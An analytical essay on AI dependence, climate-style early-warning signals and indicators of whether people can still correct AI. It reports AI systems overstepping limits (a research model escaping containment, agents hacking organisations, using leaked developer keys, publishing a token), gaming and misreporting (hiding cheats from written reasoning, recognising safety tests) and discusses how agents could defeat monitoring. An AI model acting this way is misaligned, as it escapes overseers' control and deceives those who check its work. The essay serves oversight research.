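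They then looked for the effect in about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. It also turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

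Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and they don't know why variety drops after an update. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean that people's beliefs are false or hard to change, as lock-in requires.

### Attempts to remove AI systems

Removing an AI system directly tests whether people can do without it. In the Norwegian trial, the clinics managed without theirs, but most larger removals have replaced one AI system with another.

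In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the armed forces use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department got six months to phase them out, and at about the same time OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in March, so the six-month deadline is better evidence of how long the government expected removal to take than of how long it actually takes. Even a complete phase-out would have only changed the department's supplier, leaving it just as dependent on AI.

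Companies may find a model harder to replace once they have built products on it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models and that removing them later would take years. The Record (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives, and their estimate is a warning in support of those aims rather than a measurement. If the estimate is right, each year of adoption makes switching away harder, as in Arthur's model.

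The protest over GPT-4o shows a different kind of dependence, in which users become attached to one model. OpenAI restored the model in 2025 but withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protest delayed the removal by about six months, and nearly all users switched to other models in that time.

No government has built a tax office or an army around AI and then tried to run it without AI. This case matters most for gradual disempowerment, and the examples so far provide little evidence about it.

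### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, each change reinforces the next and meets little resistance. But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

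Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls both the technology and what people may say about it. Countries are therefore more likely to follow different paths than to slide into dependence together. Some people will grow attached to AI systems and defend them, while others will resent them as a threat to their freedom. Fear of a breakthrough could change the course of AI development before the breakthrough arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", and the reaction to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 might be a mild early case.

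Defenders of the gradual scenario can accept nearly all of this. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice what is happening and still fail to stop it. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. The machine-breakers had less, and the machines spread anyway. Once employers and governments no longer need people's work, a strike does them little harm, and an automated police force won't side with the strikers. Jedlička concedes that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order. Resistance therefore has to come while employers and governments still need people's work.

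The point about diverging countries is harder to answer. For people to be permanently disempowered everywhere, either no important country keeps them in charge, or the countries that do lose out to the rest. How badly those countries would lose out depends on how much human control slows their economic growth. A country whose economy grows 1% a year more slowly than its rivals' is about 18% smaller relative to them after 20 years, and can probably still defend itself. If the difference is 10% a year, it is about 85% smaller, and its voters may decide to give up human control themselves.

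## Do climate science's early warnings work, and would they work for AI?

Dependence on AI could deepen for years without any event marking the last chance to reverse it. To act in time, people would need an early-warning signal, a measurement that changes before a system crosses a threshold. Climate scientists have looked for such signals in ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. Most of their methods rely on critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

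### How critical slowing down works

In the ice-sheet equation, dx/dt = p + x − x³, the ice is present while x rests near −1. If a warm summer pushes x slightly away from its resting value, the disturbance y shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

dy/dt = −λy, where λ = 3x² − 1

The recovery rate λ is the slope of the right-hand side at the resting value, with the sign reversed. As the pressure p rises, the resting value moves up from −1 towards −0.58, and λ falls from 2 to zero. The tipping point is where λ reaches zero and nothing pulls a small disturbance back.

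Researchers can estimate λ without waiting for a big disturbance, because the weather constantly supplies small ones. Suppose random shocks add σ² to the variance of x (its average squared distance from the resting value) in each unit of time. Recovery removes variance at 2λ times its current value. The two effects balance when

variance = σ²/2λ

Successive readings are also correlated, because part of each disturbance is still there at the next reading. After a time Δt the remaining part is exp(−λΔt), which is also the correlation between the two readings. Variance and correlation therefore both rise as λ falls:

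| Pressure p | λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance compared with p = 0 | Correlation at Δt = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Variance little more than doubles over the first three-quarters of the way to the tipping point at 0.385, and most of the increase comes after that.

Close to the tipping point, λ² falls in almost a straight line as the pressure p rises, so researchers can estimate the tipping point by extending the line to zero. Perfect measurements of λ at pressures of 0 and 0.1 would give an estimate of 0.34, while perfect measurements at 0.2 and 0.3 would give 0.37. Both estimates are too low because the relationship between λ² and p is curved farther from the tipping point.

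Detecting a warning in real measurements also requires long records. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives a formula for the required length. To show reliably, at 95% confidence, that variance has risen between p = 0 and p = 0.3, an observer needs readings over about 45 units of time at each pressure, and the pressure must stay nearly constant during each period. But the ice passes its point of no return only about 17 units after p jumps from 0 to 0.4.

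### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, and *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that it takes at least 29–67 years of such data to detect a decline. Early warning of a collapse may require a much longer record. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

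Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen instead used sea surface temperature records, which go back to 1870. They subtracted twice the global average from the temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic to separate the effect of the circulation from that of global warming. Both variance and correlation had risen. Assuming that the circulation is approaching a tipping point like the one in the ice-sheet equation, and that the pressure on it grows steadily, they estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century. They first gave a 95% confidence interval of 2025–2095 and later corrected it to 2037–2109.

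Their figures also show that the period for a useful warning is narrow. When variance is measured over 50 years of data at a time, a rise is a reliable signal only from roughly 60 to 20 years before the tipping point. Before that the rise is too small to detect, and after that a random shock is likely to cause the collapse before the tipping point is reached.

In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) accept that the circulation might collapse and may already have become less stable, but they dispute the predicted date. The equation that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted always has a tipping point, so Morr and colleagues tried a slightly more flexible equation that need not have one. It fitted the record at least as well and projected a smooth weakening with no collapse. When they used the original method to analyse 1,000 artificial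 records generated from this second equation, it predicted collapses around mid-century, even though the simulated system never collapses.

The confidence interval was also too narrow. It depends on a penalty that stops one of the equation's parameters from becoming very small. Without the penalty, the interval runs from 2042 to 2834 with the original code, and to 5108 with an improved version.

The temperature record had problems too. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average from it, partly because they expected northern seas to warm twice as fast. But at similar latitudes in the Pacific, the sea has warmed at almost exactly the global rate. When Morr and colleagues corrected the record's weighting of different areas and excluded places covered by sea ice, it no longer passed the original test for a significant rise in variance and correlation. Some of the same researchers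 had found in 2024 that other data sets and ways of representing the circulation gave dates from 2050 to 8065, even if the method's assumptions were right.

The result from the artificial records seems to me the most damaging. If a method predicts a mid-century collapse in records where none is coming, its mid-century date for the real Atlantic is very unreliable, but that doesn't make a collapse less likely.

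In simulations, detecting an approaching tipping point is easier than locating it. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tested a method on 100 runs of a system with a tipping point at a pressure of 3.08. The method raised an alarm before the tipping point in every run. In the runs where the alarm came earliest, at pressures below 2.4, its estimate of the tipping point was much too low. The method used 100 readings at each pressure, taken after the system had settled. Nobody has such data for the Atlantic.

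As of late 2026, researchers still disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) has weakened. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports signals that imply a tipping point is approaching, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds evidence against past weakening. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) reports indirect evidence of weakening, because the Gulf Stream has been moving north near Cape Hatteras. In the paper's simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed.

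According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, climate models consistently project that the circulation will weaken until 2100. None of the models in the IPCC's latest assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the IPCC lowered its confidence in that finding from high to medium. Lohmann (2026) notes in *Predicting tipping points* that some current models produce a collapse within the next two centuries.

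### False alarms and missed collapses

Researchers often test early-warning signals on collapses that have already happened. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)*, for example, finds that more than a thousand years before the wet period ended, the climate began to flicker, with extreme events lasting 20–80 years. Studying only collapses can make a signal look more reliable than it is. Suppose 10 out of 100 lakes are about to collapse, and a signal appears in 8 of those 10 but also in 18 of the other 90. A study of the collapsed lakes would find the signal in 80% of them. But a new lake that shows the signal would have only about a 31% chance of collapsing, because only 8 of the 26 lakes with the signal collapse.

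In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues add that even when researchers choose the variable, filter and alarm level that best fit past collapses, those choices can fail on future ones.

Random shocks cause further errors. If the shocks get bigger, variance rises even though λ has not changed. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) tested this in six simulated systems. In most of them, variance was no better than chance at telling a system approaching its tipping point from one whose shocks had temporarily grown. Correlation could serve as a check, because its formula, exp(−λΔt), does not include the size of the shocks, but the formula assumes that each shock is independent of the last. Morr and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the Atlantic method predicted a collapse date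 for a system with no tipping point, because its shocks were correlated and changed over time.

A single large shock can also cause a collapse without any slowing down. In the ice-sheet equation at p = 0, a push of just over 1 carries x past the boundary at 0, and λ is still 2 just before the push. Sometimes a system flickers before it collapses, switching back and forth between its two states. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise flickering, and it did far better than variance in simulations. On real data, it detected flickering in an ancient climate record from Ethiopia and in the body temperatures of two dormice about to hibernate, but missed it in two other dormouse records.

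Other systems can collapse because conditions change too quickly. A waiter can stand anywhere in a restaurant with a full tray, but he spills the drinks if he sets off too suddenly. Checking how steady the tray is at each table would not warn him of this. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* explains that the usual statistics fail for collapses caused by shocks or rapid change, because they assume small disturbances around a state that changes slowly.

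Warnings also come later when pressure rises quickly past an ordinary threshold. Lohmann simulated 10,000 copies of a simple system under such pressure. Variance and correlation across the copies rose sharply only long after the pressure had crossed the threshold. An observer with one record would have seen a much weaker signal. Such a warning might still come before the point of no return, but people would have to reverse the pressure quickly.

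Some systems collapse with no visible warning because observers are measuring the wrong quantity. In several models, the strength of the Atlantic circulation doesn't become more variable before it collapses. The slowing down happens in particular combinations of conditions, and other quantities may barely respond until just before the collapse. Lohmann also points out that slowing down doesn't show what state the system will move to. Simulations of Greenland have found stable states in which only the northern or only the southern ice remains, and the statistics could look the same before a partial collapse as before a total one.

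Real slowing down can also cause false alarms. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a pressure that rose almost to the tipping point and then fell again. The system did become less stable, so the method correctly detected the trend, but it predicted a collapse that did not happen.

### A fast system driven by a slow one

Ashwin and colleagues also simulated pairs of systems in which a slow system puts pressure on a fast one that reacts 20 times as quickly. When the pressure depended on the slow system's state at all times, early warnings for the fast system worked to some extent. But predictions made before the slow system's collapse were no better than random guesses when the slow system exerted extra pressure only during that collapse.

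The fast system is under no unusual pressure until the slow one starts to collapse, so until then its variance and correlation contain no trend to extrapolate, however long the record. If the slow system takes a century to reach its tipping point and then five years to collapse, any warning about the fast system has to come within those five years. Ashwin and colleagues think something similar could happen if the Greenland ice sheet collapsed, because the flow of meltwater into the North Atlantic would peak during the collapse.

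AI development could have the same structure. Suppose companies spend ten years automating AI research, the last steps then take six months, and the resulting models can break into computer networks faster than defenders can repair them. Ten years of records on how quickly defenders recover from attacks might show nothing unusual. The signal would appear during the six months, leaving governments little time to respond. Monitoring the automation of research could give more warning, just as monitoring the ice sheet would in the climate example.

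### Could the method work for AI?

None of these studies applies the method to AI adoption or training, but its requirements are clear enough to check. The system must have a stable state it returns to after disturbances, and the pressure on it must change slowly compared with its recovery. Observers also need a long record of a variable that is known to slow down before the collapse.

AI capabilities don't meet the first requirement because benchmark scores and training compute keep growing instead of fluctuating around a resting value. An increase in their variance therefore isn't evidence that they are losing stability. Institutions are better candidates, since a hospital's waiting list or a regulator's backlog often returns to a normal level after a bad month. The share of work that people do without AI might also have a stable level for a while.

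The pressure is changing too fast for early warnings to work, even in a model of AI adoption that has critical slowing down. In the model by Park and colleagues, if fully skilled people briefly delegate a little of their work to AI, the habit fades at a rate of γ(1 − K), where K is AI's ability relative to an expert's and γ sets how quickly people change their habits. The rate halves when K rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so this slowing could in principle serve as a warning.

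But Park and colleagues estimate that K rose from 0.86 to 0.96 in 25 months. If γ is 5 a year, a burst of delegation takes about 1.4 years to shrink to 37% of its original size when K is 0.86, and 5 years when K is 0.96. The pressure would change greatly before people had recovered from a single disturbance. Most of the skill in their simulation also disappears well before the recovery rate reaches zero at K = 1.

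Records of AI use are also short. The ice-sheet example needed 45 units of time, about 90 times as long as a disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its original size at p = 0. If an institution takes three months to recover to that extent, showing a similar loss of stability would require about 22 years of data from before the change and another 22 from after it, but ChatGPT is only four years old. For quantities that recover within a day, each period would require only about three months of data, so short records are less of an obstacle for the queue at a hospital's scanner, for example, than for public trust in government.

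Comparing many institutions at one time might remove the need for a long record. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) studies statistics calculated from a single snapshot of many connected units. Across five networks, five common indicators were inconsistent with each other, and the same indicator could rise in one case and fall in another. One reason is that units differ even when nothing is wrong. A big city hospital and a small rural one, for example, will always have different waiting lists, and this difference can hide the change observers are looking for. Comparing each unit with its own past makes the variance more reliable but barely improves several of the other indicators.

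The remaining requirement is a variable known to slow down before the collapse, and nobody knows which variable that is for AI. A researcher could test hundreds of candidates, from staff turnover to the time courts take to decide cases, but some would show rising variance and correlation by chance. Oceanographers still disagree about what to measure, even though they understand the physics of the system they study fairly well.

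I would therefore give little weight to any date for an AI tipping point calculated from rising variance. I would also take little reassurance from a lack of such signals.

### Measuring recovery directly

The idea behind critical slowing down is still useful when people can create or observe a clear disturbance, because they can then time the recovery directly instead of inferring it from years of small fluctuations. If a disturbance halves in time T, the recovery rate is about 0.69/T.

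Suppose a hospital switches off its AI scheduling system for one day every six months. The extra backlog takes two days to halve after the January test and five days after the July test. The hospital learns from these two short tests, without decades of data, that the backlog's recovery rate has fallen from 0.35 to 0.14 a day. This is a slightly larger proportional fall than the one between p = 0 and p = 0.3 in the ice-sheet equation.

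Slower recovery could have other causes, such as a flu outbreak or a shortage of nurses. The hospital could check by comparing its recovery with that of hospitals that use less AI, or by repeating the test when staffing is normal. Governments could also compare how long organisations take to recover from accidental disturbances, such as a cloud outage that affects hundreds of them on the same day.

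A series of such tests could show that an institution is becoming less resilient, but not when it will fail. The hospital has no equation for how far its recovery rate can fall before the backlog grows without limit. It also can't infer much from a one-day test about a three-month outage, which might exhaust the staff or require a rota that nobody remembers how to draw up by hand. And the tests can't detect a danger in time if it arrives before the next test is due.

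Climate scientists have responded to the weaknesses of general statistics by looking for signals tied to a known mechanism. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) found that the results of the usual statistics depended on which years they analysed, even for a collapse they had simulated. They propose measuring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, which in their model reaches a minimum before the collapse. The hospital's equivalent would be the number of staff who can still run the schedule without AI. If that number fell from 12 to 3 in two years, the managers would have good reason to start training people, regardless of the variance of the waiting list.

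## Which observable signals would show that correction is becoming infeasible?

A hospital can measure something its recovery depends on by counting the staff who can still run its schedule without AI. The same approach works for AI development as a whole. People can correct it only if they can see what AI systems are doing, stop them, and direct the research that produces the next ones, and if they have the will and authority to act. Most of these conditions can be measured at least in part, and companies and outside researchers published several such measurements in the second half of 2026.

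### Seeing what AI systems do

Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to check that text for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a "fragile" opportunity and asks developers to consider how their training decisions might affect it.

Training can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats the model failed to mention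 rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

At the start, about 11 of every 100 cheats were silent. If the total rose from 100 to 126, about 46 were silent at the end, roughly four times as many. Anyone who judged the run by the model's words would have seen a large improvement.

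The share of silent cheats is a useful indicator, but researchers can calculate it only from the cheats they found in some other way. If a model learned to hide its cheating from those other checks too, the measured share could fall.

Researchers can test whether reading a model's reasoning helps catch bad behaviour by planting cases of it and comparing two monitors, one that sees the model's actions and reasoning and one that sees only its actions. If the first catches 90 of 100 planted cases and the second catches 70, reading the reasoning helps catch 20 more. If both catch 70, it doesn't improve detection, however open the reasoning looks. That would be alarming, because investigators would have lost one of their main sources of evidence about what a model intends.

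*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a related test, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and records how often its normal checks catch the attempt. Small tests of this kind provide little evidence, because a company that catches all 20 attempts could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to about 14% of such attempts. To show at the same confidence that it misses under 1%, it would have to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the company would learn only about the kinds of sabotage it had thought of.

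Recent evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining improved the first, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can increase the second. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

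Some warning signs go unnoticed until someone builds a test for them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, controls its written reasoning better than any current model does. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Outside access to unreleased models

Outsiders can check a company's account of its models only if the company gives them access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's safety document of 18 November, says that third parties test the company's most capable models before public release. Before that, employees use the models in their daily work, and the models can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

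A rule that requires outside testing before release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July, because it was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published investigations only after the attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover some internal use, out of concern that a model might get around oversight.

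The delay between a model's first internal use and its first outside test is worth tracking. For the strongest models, outside testing should start no later than internal use. It would be alarming if companies increasingly kept those models for themselves and refused to let outsiders test them. Amodei's promise to give evaluators access like an employee's would help, but the number of evaluators could still be a misleading measure if they lacked the time or permission to examine what matters.

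### Stopping them

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped its offline training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

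OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and stopped running them with tools. It will not resume training the model involved and plans to start a new run instead.

OpenAI also introduced a faster way to stop models. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research task needs this system's permission to keep using a model, so researchers don't have to write a stop function into every program. If the system breaks down, output stops. Halting can take up to 35 seconds because computers store the permissions briefly before checking them again, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

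With such a halt in September, the run could have ended about 19 minutes after the misbehaviour began, instead of nearly three hours. Nearly all of that time would have gone on noticing the problem and confirming the alert, so faster detection would now help much more than cutting the last 35 seconds. A team of 10,000 agents, the size OpenAI has used on a single mathematical problem, does more than 3,000 agent-hours of work in 19 minutes.

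The halt applies to research. OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown arrangements, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. A halt at OpenAI also can't stop a copy of a model that someone has moved to other computers. Interrupting research for 11 days is a much easier decision than withdrawing a product that hospitals and banks rely on. The September pause was an encouraging test of OpenAI's willingness to interrupt research, but it didn't test whether OpenAI would withdraw such a product.

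It also did not test whether competitors would stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced an earlier two-week pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. By late September, though, Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

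A better indicator than the halt time would be the time from an agent's first forbidden action to a complete stop, measured in unannounced drills. It would be alarming if that time became longer than agents need to copy themselves elsewhere, or if companies started exempting important systems from the drills. Good results could still be misleading, because drills use behaviour that their designers know how to recognise.

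### Directing the research

People could keep the ability to see and stop individual systems but lose track of the research that produces new ones. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI can narrow this gap by helping people check results, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

Suppose a company's AI systems propose 1,000 code changes a week and its staff can properly review 900. If the number of changes doubles each year while reviewing capacity grows by 30%, the unreviewed share rises from 10% to 42% after one year and 62% after two. Because output and reviewing capacity are both growing, the company has to compare them to see the problem.

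Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Five, such as AI's scores on research tasks, come from experiments, and two come from staff surveys. Three, such as how researchers spend their time, come from daily operations. The other four describe the organisation, including the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes on computing.

Four of the 14 metrics bear most directly on whether people are still in charge: how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, how many of AI's errors get past reviewers, how often AI systems try to subvert the research, and what they are allowed to do without human approval. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. A growing role for AI in high-stakes decisions is much more worrying if its errors are becoming more common than if they are becoming rarer.

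Counts of subversion incidents need particularly careful interpretation. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had used developer keys they found online to get Census Bureau data, and that a model had published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. A rise in the number of such incidents could mean that models are behaving worse, that companies are looking harder or that they are using more AI. If incidents rise from 4 to 12 while agents' working time rises from 1 million to 10 million hours, the rate has fallen by 70%, but people still have three times as many incidents to deal with.

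### How much of the research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate AI's contributions or miss the human judgement behind them.

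Two readings are too few for a forecast. If the share keeps growing by about 4 percentage points a month, it will reach 90% near the end of 2027. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve common in the spread of new technologies, fitted to the same two readings, it will reach 90% in about February 2027. It could also level off at 40% if the remaining work is harder to automate.

Google's October report appears to provide contrary evidence, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to the report, AI is automating some components of the research, but humans remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

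The two companies measured different things, so both could be right, even about the same laboratory. Suppose AI takes over 26% of the work and does it instantly, while people do the other 74% at their old speed. If the tasks must be done in sequence, the whole process runs only 1.35 times as fast. If the slowest step is waiting for chips, the process may not speed up at all. A company can therefore hand over much of the direction of its research to AI before anyone notices faster progress. Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

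Another signal is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its models' loss over time, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (2026) calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

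This doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, since more compute, better data or a human discovery could have contributed. A model that predicts OpenAI's code unusually well also may not have improved as much at other things. The acceleration would be more alarming if it remained after researchers accounted for compute and appeared on many kinds of text. OpenAI also found that models with lower perplexity (a measure that falls with the loss) are better at reasoning without writing anything down, so the same progress may be making models harder to monitor.

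*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what value its automation metrics would trigger limits. A fixed limit on the share of research led by AI would be a poor one, since a company could safely automate 80% of its research if its staff understood the results and could change course. A better test would be to ask researchers to explain an important AI-led result, find an error planted in it and redirect the project without AI's help. If most of them failed, the company would have automated too much, even if AI led only 26% of its research.

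### The will and authority to act

A government that could stop AI development may decide that it can't afford to. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock-market boom. US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09. On these figures, the direct cost of losing the boom would be much smaller than that of a recession the country survived.

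The reading would be more alarming if the government's own economists expected a halt to cause a severe recession. But the national average can understate political exposure, because the losses might fall mostly on a few regions or on banks that had lent money for data centres. The estimate also leaves out what would happen if firms had to stop using AI for work they no longer knew how to do themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to list on the stock market. Those listings would give many more savers a reason to oppose a halt.

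Lobbying is harder to measure. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that technology investors and executives were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI rules. Spending alone is a weak indicator because it can fail to change policy, and some AI companies spend money on the other side. The warning sign would be a bill that repeatedly failed after companies opposed it, even though most voters and legislators supported it. Barnett rates company influence as reversible, so one such failure would not be a point of no return.

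In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development. That poll is old by the standards of AI, and it asked about rules in general. Support might be much lower for a rule that took away a tool people used every day. Pollsters could ask regular users whether they would accept losing their AI assistant for six months, and track whether their answers change as they depend on it more.

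How much companies spend on safety is also evidence of their willingness to correct problems. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute. If the company cut that under pressure from competitors, even though its models had become no easier to trust, outsiders would learn before any accident that competition could make it less cautious.

Companies willing to stop may not be legally allowed to do so together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and TechSpot reported that Altman's support for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A ruling against such agreements would signal that voluntary coordination is becoming less feasible,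 though this would matter less if a government could order the pause itself.

### Mapping milestones with canaries

Most of these indicators track conditions people already know to watch. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a way to find other indicators. They call early warning signs "canaries", after the birds miners once used to detect poisonous air.

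The method starts with a feared capability or event. Experts list the milestones that would probably come before it and draw arrows from each one to those it makes possible. Researchers then look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, since reaching one would bring progress on several routes at once. These milestones become the canaries, and someone has to monitor them and alert the people who can respond.

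Suppose the feared capability is a team of AI agents that can defeat a company's monitoring. Experts might list five milestones:

- solving hard problems without writing out the reasoning
- controlling what the written reasoning reveals
- recognising safety tests
- passing messages between agents that should be isolated
- finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without human help

An AI that can recognise safety tests might behave well only during them. An AI that can solve hard problems without written reasoning might plan secretly, recognise tests without revealing it, and send subtler messages to other agents. The second ability would be the better canary, or early warning sign, because it might lead to three of these behaviours rather than one.

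The map is invented, but some real evidence points to progress on every milestone. OpenAI's two indirect measures cover the first two milestones. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour accordingly. In July, agents in the Hugging Face incident used an internal software service as a message board. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. None of this shows that agents can reliably defeat monitoring, and OpenAI's monitors did detect the September escape.

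Cremer and Whittlestone tried their method on progress towards high-level machine intelligence. Their experts suggested milestones such as flexible memory, the ability to store information in a form that a system can reuse and update. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but researchers could still disagree about whether today's models have that ability. A useful canary therefore needs a test that people agree on in advance. The map can also miss a route to high-level machine intelligence, so the absence of warnings is reassuring only to the extent that the experts have thought of the possible routes.

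### The companies' own thresholds

Companies try to connect such measurements to action by setting thresholds in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two main levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice.

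In August 2026 this threshold led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks, after the company found early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and by 11 September it had launched the model with stronger safeguards. The threshold was designed only to give the company time for safety work, and it did provide some.

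OpenAI's framework gives two indicators that self-improving AI has reached the Critical level. The leading indicator is a superhuman AI research scientist. The lagging indicator is making improvements as large as a new model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for instance four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. If it took three months to confirm the lagging indicator, OpenAI would build about three new generations in that time at four weeks per generation.

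Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar tests. Since 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a threshold for AI that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. A company that waits to measure the acceleration can confirm that a speed threshold has been crossed only after the dangerous period has begun, so it also needs to act on forecasts.

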